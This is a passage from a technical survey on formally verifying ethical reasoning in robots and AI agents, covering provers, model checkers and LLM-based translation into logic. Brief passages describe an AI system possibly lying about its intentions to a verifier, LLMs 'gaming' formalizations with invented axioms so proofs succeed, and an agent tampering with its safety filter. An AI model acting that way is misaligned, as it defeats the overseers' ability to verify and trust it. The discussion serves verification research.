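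For example, a theorem prover might search forever for a proof that the care robot may not give p paracetamol. A model finder can show that no such proof exists by finding a single world in which p is allergic to penicillin, penicillin harms p, paracetamol harms nobody, and giving paracetamol is permitted.

If Nitpick finds no model, this does not prove that Γ is inconsistent, because Γ might have only infinite models. A theorem prover has to derive a contradiction to establish that. For the faulty chart that both records and denies an allergy, the premises without the consistency axiom have a model in which the robot considers no world possible and therefore believes everything. Adding the axiom rules out every model, and a prover can quickly derive a contradiction from the two entries. A designer should check the premises for consistency before looking for any verdict.

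In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) applied these tools to the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent is rationally committed to accepting that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. They first tested whether their logic made everything true obligatory, which would leave no room for wrongdoing, and Nitpick found a counterexample showing that it did not. They also tested whether a sentence that is true whenever someone utters it must be true in every world. Nitpick found a counterexample with one speaker and two worlds, where the sentence is true in the speaker's world and false in the other. In the course of the work, they found and fixed some minor problems in Gewirth's argument.

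### How well the provers perform

*Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems by Translation to Classical Logics* (Steen, Sutcliffe and Benzmüller, 2022) compares this kind of translation with "native" provers, which work directly in modal logic. It tests them on 580 problems from the QMLTP library, each posed in several logics, with a limit of 60 seconds per attempt. The table covers the four logics that the native provers support, with three kinds of domain for each, making 6,960 tasks.

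| Program | Approach | Theorems proved | Non-theorems refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vampire | Translation to first-order logic | 3,345 | 1,890 |
| MleanCoP | Native | 3,338 | 1,533 |
| Leo-III | Translation to higher-order logic | 3,262 | 0 |
| nanoCoP-M | Native | 2,892 | 1,606 |
| Nitpick | Translation to higher-order logic | 0 | 2,385 |

Together, the programs in the comparison settled 6,161 of the tasks. In S5, the usual logic of knowledge, Vampire proved 1,252 theorems and MleanCoP 1,145. MleanCoP did better in S4, a weaker logic without negative introspection, proving 908 theorems to Vampire's 843. Nitpick refuted the most non-theorems, which matters for machine ethics because designers spend much of their time on theories that are still wrong.

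*TPTP World Infrastructure for Non-classical Logics* (Steen and Sutcliffe, 2025) reports more recent results on TPTP, the standard library of test problems for theorem provers, which now includes modal logic. Of its 107 first-order modal theorems with quantifiers, Leo-III, Vampire and the prover E each proved 84 by translation. The two native provers proved 5 each. They could attempt only 25 problems, because they support only certain logics and certain assumptions about names and domains.

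These numbers are encouraging, but the test problems differ from those in machine ethics. None of the 215 problems in the modal part of TPTP uses KD45, the usual logic of belief, although TPTP's language can express it and has operators named "believes" and "knows". Each problem also has only one kind of modality, so none combines belief with obligation or the beliefs of two agents. QMLTP has 20 further problems with several modalities, of which Vampire solved 19. Neither comparison includes ShadowProver. Govindarajulu and colleagues say that there is no similar reasoner for DCEC to compare it with, and they plan to isolate fragments of DCEC that would make benchmarks possible.

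Provers also make mistakes. In the QMLTP tests, MleanCoP and nanoCoP-M contradicted each other on 11 problems, and Steen and colleagues concluded that nanoCoP-M was probably unsound. A proof that a robot's action is permissible should therefore go through a separate checker. Steen and Sutcliffe describe one called GDV, which confirms that a proof is not circular, starts from the given premises and ends in a contradiction. It then uses a trusted prover to check each step. Leo-III writes its proofs in the format that GDV reads, but these proofs refer to accessible worlds instead of beliefs. Translating them back into the original logic, so that a doctor or an accident investigator could follow them, is still future work.

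### Model checking

A theorem prover can cover infinitely many cases with one proof, whereas a model checker tests a property state by state. For a finite model, the checker needs no human guidance and always finishes, given enough time and memory. If the property fails, the checker returns the steps that led to the failure. But quantifiers have to range over a fixed list of things, and the number of states grows quickly as the list gets longer.

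AJPF, a model checker for programs written in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, also defines belief differently. Bφ is true if φ is in the agent's belief base, its list of stored facts, so the agent does not automatically believe what follows from those facts. Model checking can therefore catch a robot that acts before it has combined the relevant facts, an error that a proof about a logically omniscient agent would miss.

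In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used AJPF on an agent that controls an unmanned aircraft. The agent falls back on ethical reasoning when something unexpected happens and it has to choose among newly generated plans. It has a ranked list of ethical concerns. To compare two plans, it ignores the concerns that both violate and compares the most serious remaining concern that each violates. The plan that violates the more serious concern is worse. If the two concerns are equally serious, the plan that violates more concerns is worse.

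In one scenario the aircraft is on the ground at an airport. If it turns left, it damages itself and airport equipment. If it turns right, it damages itself and may hit people, and if it continues, it may hit a manned aircraft. It turns left. Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, describes three ways in which the group varied the inputs:

- They left the plans unnamed, tried every combination of violated concerns, and checked that the agent always chose the least unethical plan.
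- They fixed the plans and their consequences, varied which plans were available, and checked that the aircraft landed on a road only if it had no field to land in.
- They varied whether plans succeeded, and checked again that the agent chose the least unethical one.

Dennis gives no running times, but the work grows quickly with the number of plans and concerns. Three plans and five concerns give 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of violations to try.

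Dennis also asks what there is to prove when people have already approved the ranking and the program only applies it. The first check indeed tests only whether the program applies the ranking correctly. The check about roads and fields is more informative because it could have failed even with a correct program, for instance if someone had ranked the concerns badly.

Another of Dennis's examples is a smart home that would fail to evacuate people from a fire. It assigns a value of 10 to their safety, −1 to turning on the lights, and sometimes no value to being able to see. If it evaluates each action separately, turning on the lights at night has a negative total, so the house stays dark and nobody can find the way out. The program follows its assigned values exactly, but checking whether it always evacuates people in a fire would expose the problem.

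### A robot with a verified ethical layer

The aircraft was hypothetical, but in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues verified part of the controller of a real robot, a small humanoid called NAO. An ethical layer simulates the outcome of each available task and picks one using a version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Protecting the human comes first, then obeying orders, then protecting the robot. A second NAO plays the human. In one experiment it walks toward a dangerous object, and the first robot, despite orders to go elsewhere, intercepts it.

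The group automatically translated the layer's decision rules from Python into a model for AJPF. They did not model the physical world. Instead, the model checker supplied every combination of results that the simulation might return, such as "task 1 is safer for the human than task 2". They verified three properties for the case in which the human has given an order:

| Law | If the robot chooses task 1 over task 2, then | Time with two tasks | Time with three tasks |
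|---|---|---|---|
| First | Task 1 is not significantly more dangerous for the human | 43 s | 64 h |
| Second | If task 1 is worse for obeying the order, it is safer for the human | 48 s | 73 h |
| Third | If task 1 is more dangerous for the robot, it is better for obeying the order or safer for the human | 52 s | 76 h |

The model had 1,192 states with two tasks and 1,708,076 with three, more than 1,400 times as many. The group's first attempt with three tasks allowed any combination of comparisons, and they stopped it after a week. Some combinations were circular, with task 1 better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1, and the robot then chose nothing. The group excluded circular comparisons to get the times in the last column, and could then also prove that the robot always chooses some task. They argue informally that circular comparisons cannot occur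 in reality, and suggest monitoring such assumptions while the robot runs.

Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient, but the robot compared five in the interception experiments. Extending the result to five tasks requires a further argument that adding tasks cannot change how any two tasks compare.

The three printed formulas use the sign ≺ to compare tasks, but no single reading of the sign makes all of them match their descriptions. The text states that task 1 ≺ task 2 means task 1 is preferable, but under that reading the formula for the first law implies that the robot never chooses the task that is safer for the human. The mistake is probably only in the notation, as with the doctrine of double effect, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell exactly what the model checker confirmed.

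The verification covers the robot's choice given the simulation's results, but not the simulation's accuracy. In the interception experiments, the simulation misjudged how long the robots would take to move, and the robot reached the "human" from the side instead of the front. It still arrived in time because it updated its plan about once a second.

### Invariants for conflicting moral rules

Mermet and Simon, in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, prefer theorem proving because model checkers work poorly on large systems and usually can't handle quantifiers. In their method, GDT4MAS, a designer describes each agent as a tree of goals and states an invariant, a property that must stay true whatever the agent does. A program then generates the first-order formulas to prove. Each part of the tree produces its own small formulas, which keeps each proof short.

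Moral rules can conflict, so no agent can keep all of them as invariants. For example, one rule limits a car to 30 km/h on ice, and another requires at least 80 km/h on a highway. Mermet and Simon add an "ethical rule" that ranks the moral rules in each context, and they turn the ranking into a consistent invariant:

- The higher-ranked rule holds wherever it applies.
- The lower-ranked rule holds wherever the higher one does not apply.
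- Where both apply, the agent satisfies both if it can.

If safety ranks first, the car must stay below 30 km/h on an icy highway.

The main example has three agents trying to arrange a meeting. Agent C can't make the date that A proposed and has to give a reason. C ranks not hurting people above telling the truth. The possible reasons are that C has a date with A's wife, that C is sick, that A is bad at organising meetings, and that C had an accident with B's car. The first and third would hurt A. The invariant therefore requires C to give A the true reason if it is the illness or the accident, and otherwise to give one of these two as an excuse.

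Mermet and Simon derive this invariant but do not specify C's behaviour or prove that C maintains the invariant, and they report no proof times. A proof attempt might also be inconclusive, since a failed proof does not show that the agent is at fault.

They don't work out what C must tell B, but the same rules determine it. Only the car accident would hurt B, so if C really has a date with A's wife, C must lie to A but tell B the truth. The invariant counts an answer as hurtful only if it hurts the person who receives it, so an agent that told B about the date would pass verification.

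## Getting the premises from sensors, learned models and text

A prover needs formulas, but a deployed robot has camera images, neural network outputs and doctors' notes. The system must convert these into premises such as B Allergic(p, penicillin). Axioms about actions can then extend the robot's beliefs to the outcomes of its plans, but they cannot supply the initial beliefs.

### What a verifier must be able to see

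Govindarajulu and Bringsjord set a grey-box requirement for testing a system's actions against the doctrine of double effect. The verifier must be able to state at any moment what the system intends, what it does not intend, and which actions it must not take.

| Type of system | What the verifier can see | Can it check double effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | Inputs and actions | No |
| Grey box | Intentions and prohibitions as well | Yes, if Γ supplies the rest |
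| White box | Everything the system intends, believes and knows | Yes, in theory |

This closes the loophole in F3b, the condition that the agent intends no bad effect. If Γ contains all the agent's intentions, failing to find a bad one means there is none.

Some moral proofs need more than grey-box access, though. The care-robot proof depended on what the robot believed about an allergy, which a list of intentions and prohibitions does not show. A verifier also cannot work out the intentions from the system's utilities. Winning a million dollars has a high utility for most people, but few intend to do it, because they don't expect to succeed.

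Some systems meet the requirement by design. A classical planner receives an explicit goal, so its intention is available to the verifier, and a designer can add a ranking of actions that marks some as forbidden. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also suggest a test for means in such a plan, but it is too crude. It counts one effect as a means to another if the first is a precondition of some action and a later action produces the second. If a robot opens a ward door, goes in to collect the laundry, and then gives medicine to a patient in the corridor, the test counts the open door as a means to giving the medicine, although only collecting the laundry required it.

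A system that just maximises a reward has no explicit goal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that its designers could give it goal states in addition to the reward.

A black box could also state its intentions in words, but the verifier would then be relying on its honesty. The self-driving car that likes killing dogs might well deny that it intends to kill them. DCEC's rule for communication would then let the verifier conclude only that the car *believes* it has no such intention, and only on the assumption that the car is sincere. A sincere report can also be wrong, because the part of the system that produces it may have no access to the part that selects the action.

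### COMPAS and a loan-prediction system

Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, treat two classifiers as black boxes and take their premises from recorded decisions. The classifiers are COMPAS, which gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10, and a system that approves or rejects loan applications. They turn each person's record into facts, write five ethical properties for each system, and use the solver Z3 to test whether the facts and properties are consistent. They report that COMPAS fails three of its properties and the loan system fails two.

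The solver establishes a relation between facts and formulas. It cannot establish that the facts mean what their names suggest, and for COMPAS some of them do not:

| Statement about person i | Intended meaning | What makes it true in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Prior(i) | i has prior offences | The number of prior offences is above 0 |
| Labels(i) | COMPAS labels i a recidivist | The risk score is 5 or more |
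| Assesses(i) | COMPAS assesses i's risk | The "is_recid" column contains 1 |
| Sensitive(i) | COMPAS considers i's sensitive attributes | i is African-American |

The first two rows are reasonable. But in the public COMPAS data, "is_recid" records whether the person later reoffended, and a person's race is no evidence that the system considered race.

These definitions undermine the second COMPAS property, that the system ought to assess people without using sensitive attributes. Its formula is ∀i O(¬Sensitive(i) → Assesses(i)), but the version that Priya and Rao show for Z3 omits the O. Under the table's definitions, that version means that everyone who is not African-American reoffended. A single white defendant who did not reoffend makes this false, regardless of how COMPAS works.

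The third property has a different problem. It is meant to forbid labelling people as recidivists on the basis of sensitive attributes, and the formula is ∀i ¬P(Sensitive(i) → Labels(i)), where P means "it is permitted that". Priya and Rao define Pφ as ¬O¬φ, so the formula is equivalent to:

∀i O(Sensitive(i) ∧ ¬Labels(i))

This means that every defendant ought to be African-American and have a low score. The corresponding property for loans means that every applicant ought to be a woman whom the system rejects. To express "on the basis of", a formula has to compare the actual decision with the one the system would have made if the person's race or gender had been different. Priya and Rao define such a condition elsewhere in the paper, but testing it would require running the system again with the attribute changed, because recorded decisions alone are not enough.

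Other properties are too easy to satisfy. The loan system is obliged to give every applicant a decision, but the formula for this, O(Approved(i) ∨ ¬Approved(i)), is true even for an applicant whose form got lost. Rejected applicants must be able to appeal, but the algorithm defines "i may appeal" as "the system rejected i", so this property holds whether or not anyone would hear the appeal.

The most informative result is that the loan system treated some similar applicants differently. Priya and Rao describe this as a gender disparity, but the formula compares only credit scores and incomes. Any lender with a cutoff would fail this test if two similar applicants fell on opposite sides of the cutoff. Priya and Rao present their results as an illustration of the method and make no claims about deployed systems. They are right to be cautious, because a "not satisfied" from the solver may reflect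 a fault in the system, the data or the formula.

### Estimating what other people believe

A hospital robot may also need premises about what people believe. If a nurse left the room before a doctor changed a prescription, the robot should warn the nurse, but only if it infers that the nurse doesn't know about the change.

Dynamic epistemic logic describes how such beliefs change. It adds events to the possible-worlds account, and a relation that specifies which events each agent considers possible when a given event occurs. After event e occurs in world w, an agent considers the combination of world v and event f possible exactly when it considered v possible from w and considers f possible when e occurs. The nurse, who saw nothing, considers it possible only that nothing happened, and so keeps the old belief.

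Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *DEL-ToM*, use this logic to train a model that scores a language model's reasoning about beliefs. They generated 20,000 short stories in which people move objects and leave rooms, and used a simulator to calculate what each person would believe after each event. GPT-4o-mini then worked through the stories step by step, and they labelled each step right or wrong by comparing it with the simulator's results. They used these labelled steps to train a model with 8 billion parameters to score individual steps. To answer a new question, a language model generates many sequences of beliefs, called belief traces, and the scores determine which answer to select.

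The table gives accuracy on Hi-ToM, a benchmark with questions such as where Mary thinks John thinks the chocolate is.

| Model | Traces per question | Alone | With the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 75.1% | 84.5% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 1,024 | 47.4% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 75.0% | 93.5% |

These are large gains for small models, though they may be slightly overstated because Wu and colleagues selected the best of several rules for combining the scores. The scorer also improved Qwen3-4B from 84.4% to 89.4% on stories that another researcher had written by hand.

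In this method, logic guarantees only the training labels. The traces and their scores are estimates, so the selected belief enters Γ without a proof. On 2,000 test examples, the scorer classified 99.2% of steps correctly for questions about plain facts, but only 79.9% for fourth-order beliefs (what A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks).

Wu and colleagues describe a mistake by a smaller version of the scorer. After Alexander leaves the room, Elizabeth moves some asparagus while Charlotte watches. The scorer accepted the step "Charlotte thinks Alexander thinks Elizabeth thinks the asparagus is in the new place", although Alexander could not have seen the move. A robot that made this mistake about the absent nurse would conclude that no warning was needed.

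If a story is already in logical form, the simulator can calculate the beliefs exactly without a scorer. If it is in ordinary language, one could translate the events into logic and then run the simulator. The belief changes would then be exact, and only the translation would be an estimate.

### Truth values from a language model

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model inside the logic. Whenever the reasoner needs the truth value of a simple statement, it queries the model separately on whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. The researchers tested this step on two balanced sets of 400 question-and-answer pairs, one from the science benchmark GPQA and one from the general-knowledge benchmark SimpleQA. The table shows how often the larger models gave each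 combination of answers.

| Verified | Refuted | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 21% | 23% |
| No | Yes | 38% | 36% |
| Yes | Yes | 30% | 31% |
| No | No | 11% | 11% |

The contradictions in the third row would make everything provable in ordinary logic, so Allen and colleagues use a logic that tolerates them. Suppose a model both verifies and refutes that p is allergic to penicillin, and Γ contains the rule that the drug would harm everyone with this allergy. If the rule is written with the logic's special quantifier for "every A is B", it still follows that penicillin would harm p, but not that paracetamol would. The rule needs this quantifier because refuting the allergy is enough to verify "p is not allergic or p would be harmed", so that version would not establish any harm.

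Allen and colleagues prove that the proof system remains sound and complete when a language model supplies the truth values. The theorem is correct, but it requires only that each statement keep the value it first receives, which they ensure by storing the answers permanently. It would also hold if the answers were random, so it doesn't show that they are right.

The quality of the answers therefore has to be tested by experiment. The larger models gave a definite answer for about 59% of the pairs, and on those their F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.70 on GPQA and 0.74 on SimpleQA. When asked a single true-or-false question instead, they answered every time but scored 0.63 and 0.66. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current ones would probably do better. Because answers are stored permanently, a wrong answer about an allergy also stays wrong after someone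 corrects the chart. Allen and colleagues had not yet built a complete reasoner.

The table gives another reason to distrust a system's reports about itself. If a model's answers both affirm and deny almost a third of the factual claims put to it, its answer about its own intentions may also depend on the wording of the question.

### Translating moral cases into logic

A more common approach is to have a language model translate the whole case into formulas and leave the reasoning to a prover. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, tested how much the choice of logic matters. They wrote or adapted 103 cases, 47 of them in bioethics. Each has premises, a verdict and an explanation meant to connect the two. A language model translates each case into logic, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checks the premises for contradictions and tries to prove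 the verdict. If the proof fails, the model is told where and rewrites the explanation, up to three times. The table shows how often this produced a proof.

| Logic | Treatment of obligation | GPT-4o | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | No special operator | 39.8% | 42.7% |
| KD | An operator O; whatever is obligatory is permitted | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| DDLE | Conditional obligations, from a ranking of worlds | 51.5% | 60.2% |
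| DDL_CJ | Conditional obligations, plus separate ideal and actual ones | 74.8% | 61.2% |

(The DeepSeek figure for DDLE appears in print as 6019.0, evidently a slip for 60.19.)

KD's success rate was nearly double that of first-order logic, although first-order logic did best on common-sense reasoning. But a "success" means that the prover found a proof, which can happen with a bad translation. The study's version of KD has no quantifiers, and the model represents each action by a single letter. Two sentences then match whenever the model gives them the same letter, which makes proofs easier to find and could explain part of KD's advantage. None of the four logics has a belief operator, so the proofs also leave out what the agent knows.

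In one case, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises are that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good, and the verdict is that one ought to give the treatment. Only DDL_CJ led to a proof. GPT-4o had added that when a refusal is not autonomous, the obligation to promote wellbeing by giving life-saving treatment "takes precedence".

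This addition is plausible, but it settles the moral question. The prover shows that the verdict follows from it, but the only support for the addition is that a language model wrote it to make the proof work. Someone who started from the opposite verdict could use the same procedure and might get a premise in favor of respecting the refusal. Farjami and colleagues say they make no claim about how anyone should judge the cases and want to explain a decision, whatever it is. The method is reasonable for that purpose, but it does not verify that the decision is right.

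A doctor can at least read the new premise here, since it is an English sentence, and reject it. Errors in the formulas are harder to see. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists several kinds, including invented axioms, missing premises and contradictions. It uses the term "formalization gaming" for errors that make a proof succeed when a faithful translation would not have, whether or not the model intended this. Any procedure that keeps rewriting until a proof succeeds will tend to favor such errors. The check used by Farjami and colleagues guards against contradictions, but it can miss an invented axiom that is consistent with everything else.

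The prompt used to extract premises can also determine the solver's result. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the language model Gemma-4 31B extracts moral dilemmas from a text and writes each pair of competing duties as constraints for Z3. The prompt includes an instruction to make the duties exclude each other where possible, for example by asserting X for one and "not X" for the other. If Z3 then finds a conflict, this may show only that the model followed the prompt.

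A faithful translation into logic is hard even to define. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) defines it for mathematics by comparing a formula with those that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing the same sentence. Mathematicians usually agree on what a theorem says, but people who agree that one should respect autonomy may disagree about whether this covers a patient who refuses treatment while feverish. Anyone who writes the principle as a formula has to choose one of these interpretations.

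### A valid proof of the wrong verdict

Translation errors can also occur without a language model. Olson's *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025) describes a program that uses about fifty handwritten rules to translate simple norms from English into logic. Tested on 50 norms and 55 other sentences, the program recognised 48 of the norms, translated all 48 correctly and ignored 53 of the other sentences. Olson wrote the rules and selected the test sentences, so the program would probably do worse on unfamiliar text.

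Olson points out that the rules systematically replace the person in a sentence with a variable, which is an error because the program would turn "Karli should not eat in the library" into a norm for everyone. Suppose a hospital robot uses these rules, and a nurse tells it, "Karli should not eat in the recovery room," because Karli has just had stomach surgery. Jan, a diabetic patient in the same room, has low blood sugar and asks the robot for food. The robot also has a principle against helping people do what it believes they are not permitted to do.

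| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B ∀x (In(x, recovery) → ¬Permitted(x, eat)) | Premise, from the nurse's sentence |
| 2 | B In(Jan, recovery) | Premise, from the robot's camera |
| 3 | B ¬Permitted(Jan, eat) | Instantiation of line 1 and closure, with line 2 |
| 4 | ∀x (B ¬Permitted(x, eat) → ¬Permitted(r, feed(x))) | Premise, the moral principle |
| 5 | ¬Permitted(r, feed(Jan)) | Instantiation of line 4, then modus ponens with line 3 |

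The robot therefore refuses to feed a patient who urgently needs food. Every step of the proof is valid, the premises are consistent, and a separate proof checker would accept the result. The proof also describes the robot accurately, since its software did store the belief in line 1. The mistake happened before the proof began, when "Karli" became "x".

Translating line 1 back into English would expose the error, because the result is "nobody may eat in the recovery room", which the nurse never said. The correct premise is B (In(Karli, recovery) → ¬Permitted(Karli, eat)). With this premise, line 3 no longer follows, and a model finder can confirm this by finding a world in which both patients are in the recovery room and only Jan may eat.

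## What a completed proof guarantees

The proof that stopped the robot from feeding Jan was valid, but the robot was still wrong. A completed proof guarantees that the verdict is true only if the rules of the proof system are sound and every premise in Γ is true. If even one premise is false, the proof doesn't guarantee the verdict, though the verdict may still be right by luck. For example, a robot might withhold a drug because of an allergy the patient doesn't have, when the drug happens to be contaminated.

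### Four faults in the care-robot proof

The care-robot proof has three premises. The robot believes that p is allergic to penicillin (line 1). It also believes that giving people a drug they are allergic to harms them (line 2). It must not do anything it believes would harm someone (line 5). It follows that the robot must not give p penicillin.

Suppose the chart is wrong and p has no allergy. The proof is still valid because line 1 is only about what the robot believes, but p goes without a useful drug. An allergy test can catch the chart's error, but no prover or model finder can. If the designer had written line 1 with K instead of B, the premise would be false, since knowledge requires truth.

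Now suppose that the allergy is real but mild, that p has a deadly infection, and that penicillin is the only effective drug available. Nobody has told the robot about the infection. Telling it would not help, because in ordinary logic a proof from Γ is also a proof from Γ plus any further premises. Line 6 still follows after we add that p will die without the drug. The designer has to change line 5 so that an emergency can make a difference:

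∀a∀x (B Harms(a, x) ∧ ¬B Needs(x, a) → ¬Permitted(r, a))

Needs(x, a) means that x will die unless the robot does a. The proof now requires the extra premise ¬B Needs(p, give(penicillin, p)). This premise becomes false when the robot learns of the infection, and the proof then no longer applies. Clinicians are most likely to notice that the original line 5 lacks this exception, just as domain experts supplied the long-term consequences that were missing from Dyoub and Lisi's model.

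Inconsistent premises are a different kind of fault. Suppose the designer adds a rule that the robot may give any drug a doctor has prescribed, and a doctor has prescribed penicillin for p. One can then prove that the robot may switch off p's ventilator:

1. The robot may give p penicillin (from the new rule).
2. Therefore, the robot may give p penicillin or it may switch off the ventilator.
3. The robot may not give p penicillin (line 6).
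4. Therefore, the robot may switch off the ventilator.

Every step of the proof is valid, but the premises cannot all be true together, so the same steps would prove any other verdict and the proof guarantees nothing about this one. A consistency check would reveal the fault only once the facts include a patient who is prescribed a drug and allergic to it, because the two rules are compatible until then. The designer therefore has to repeat the check whenever new facts arrive, or run it in advance on a hypothetical patient of this kind.

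A proof also remains valid when the principle is mistaken. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a version of the smart home that fails to evacuate people from a fire, this time because it follows the doctrine of double effect. Having the lights on has a value of −1 because it uses electricity, and people's safety has a value of 10. At night, people can get out only if the lights are on. The doctrine therefore forbids turning on the lights, because this would use a bad effect as a means to a good one.

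Dennis and the colleagues who built the system could not agree on how to fix this. Dennis and Fisher now lean toward treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on, so that nothing bad is a means to the evacuation. This change alone would not repair their published simplified model, which would not evacuate anyone even in daylight, because the doctrine also requires an intended effect with a positive value. In the model, the intended effect of an evacuation is that people leave the house, which has no value. Their safety has a value but is not listed as an intended effect.

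Dennis and Fisher conclude that having stakeholders read and approve a formal model is not enough, and that someone should also check how the system behaves in particular scenarios. Limarga and colleagues' fifteen properties can be used to check more generally whether a formula captures the intended principle.

### Five claims that are easy to confuse

A successful proof supports only the first of the following claims. Each of them can be false while the other four are true.

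| Claim | How it could be false for the care robot | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict follows from the robot's beliefs and the principle | A bug in the prover lets through an invalid step | Run a separate proof checker |
| The beliefs are true | The laboratory mixed up two blood samples | Test the patient again |
| The beliefs are justified | A clerk guessed that p was allergic, and was right | Trace where the chart entry came from |
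| The deployed program acts as the model says | The robot gives the drug before the prover has finished | Verify or test the program itself |
| The principle is morally right | It forbids painful but useful injections | Try it on many cases and argue about it |

Epistemic logic does not represent justification. Kφ is true if φ holds in every world the agent considers possible, regardless of why the agent excludes the others. A robot that relies on the clerk's lucky guess therefore counts as knowing about the allergy, even though the clerk's next guess may well be wrong.

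In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) choose to prove that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening, written □B¬bad, rather than that nothing bad ever happens, written □¬bad. Here □ means "at every future moment" and B means "the agent believes". They therefore don't have to model the physical world, and they state that their guarantees cover the system's decisions but not the external effects of those decisions.

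The paper explains □B¬bad as meaning that the agent never believes that something bad happens, but the formula for that is □¬B bad. An agent that knows nothing about its surroundings satisfies □¬B bad, because it has no beliefs about danger. It does not satisfy □B¬bad, which requires it to believe that nothing bad happens. Anyone relying on such a result needs to know which of the two formulas the model checker confirmed. The apparent slips in the printed conditions for double effect also make it unclear which formulas were checked.

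Dennis and colleagues recommend running the model checker on the deployed program's code where possible. This is typically much slower than checking a separate model, but it avoids the risk that the model and the program differ.

### Failing to prove that an action is forbidden

Suppose a prover finds no proof that the robot is forbidden to give p the contents of an unlabelled vial. Even if a model finder confirms that no such proof exists, this only means that the prohibition does not follow from Γ.

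A designer can add a rule that grants permission, and there are two natural candidates:

- ∀a (¬B ∃x Harms(a, x) → Permitted(r, a))
- ∀a (B ¬∃x Harms(a, x) → Permitted(r, a))

The first rule permits any action that the robot does not believe is harmful. It permits giving p the unlabelled vial because the robot does not know what is in it. The second rule permits only actions that the robot believes harm nobody, so it does not permit giving the vial. It also does not permit giving most ordinary medicines, since nearly all of them occasionally harm someone, and the designer would have to relax it. The failed search for a proof does not settle how much ignorance the robot may act on, which is a moral question.

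*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that finite evidence can confirm every violation of a prohibition but cannot confirm every case of compliance. Judging programs only up to a time limit makes compliance decidable, but a checker that is always right must sometimes run for nearly the whole limit.

### From one situation to every agent

Line 6 covers one patient, one drug and one state of the robot's beliefs. If it is true, the robot may still be free to give penicillin to another allergic patient whose chart is blank. One can prove a more general statement from lines 2 and 5:

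∀x∀d (B Allergic(x, d) → ¬Permitted(r, give(d, x)))

The proof covers every patient and every drug, but only while lines 2 and 5 remain true, and only for allergies the robot believes the patient has. To cover changes in belief as well, Dennis and colleagues list the perceptions their agent could receive and have the model checker try every combination. The result holds whatever the agent perceives, as long as the list is complete.

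Both methods verify one particular agent. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, argues that no general procedure can verify every agent. In Jilk's model, an agent alternates between acting and receiving a perception, and each action depends on the history so far. Actions and perceptions are discrete symbols, and a computer could carry out the agent's policy. A standard of behaviour is a set of good histories. It must exclude some histories and always leave the agent a good way to continue. Verifying an agent means establishing that, after any good history, its next action keeps the history good.

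Jilk's proof uses Rice's theorem: if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. To see why, suppose the care robot's software runs some calculation, and the robot gives p penicillin if the calculation ever finishes. The robot obeys the prohibition if and only if the calculation runs forever. A procedure that could verify every such robot could also determine whether any given calculation finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

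The theorem needs a slightly stronger assumption than Jilk states. Jilk requires that for every perception there is a good action, but the agent must act before it receives the perception. For example, a standard that requires the agent to predict every coin toss correctly meets Jilk's requirement, because each result has a right prediction, but no policy can be sure of meeting that standard. A procedure that answered "no" for every agent would then always be right. The argument works if we assume that at least one computable policy is sure to meet the standard, which is true of most standards anyone would want to impose.

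Several kinds of restricted system escape the result:

- **Particular agents.** A developer may be able to prove by hand that one agent meets the standard. This is easy for an agent that never does anything, but very laborious for a complex one, and the developer must repeat the work after every revision.
- **Agents with a filter.** A separate component can compare each proposed action with a standard that a program can decide, and replace any action that fails. Developers can verify this component once, even if the rest of the agent keeps learning, but they must also make sure the agent cannot tamper with it.
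- **Agents that always stop.** Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that a neural network with inputs of L bits has only 2^L possible inputs, so a program could in principle test them all. Running the network in a loop until it decides to stop removes this guarantee, and a fixed limit on the number of steps restores it.

These escapes can still require a great deal of computation. Checking every possible value of a 100-bit input means checking about 10^30 cases. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which in practice means the time required can grow exponentially with the network's size. Melo and colleagues add that a decidable question can still have a bad answer, since a system that always stops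 may be thoroughly misaligned.

Jilk also objects to verifying only the part of a system that reasons about ethics. Developers could build a component that always outputs "I will choose a good action" and easily prove that it does so, but the rest of the system would determine what the system does. A more serious component might have a rule against killing humans and a list of ways to kill them, but that list can never be complete. Jilk concludes that people should stop using words like "guarantee" about general AI, but accepts that this kind of verification can be useful in a narrow, regulated domain.

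The objection is weaker for a drug round in one hospital, which is a fairly narrow domain. Even there, a proof is best treated as one piece of evidence among several. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) takes this view of complex systems in general. It also discusses evaluating them by testing and by comparing their choices with an ethicist's.

### Deriving an "ought" from an "is"

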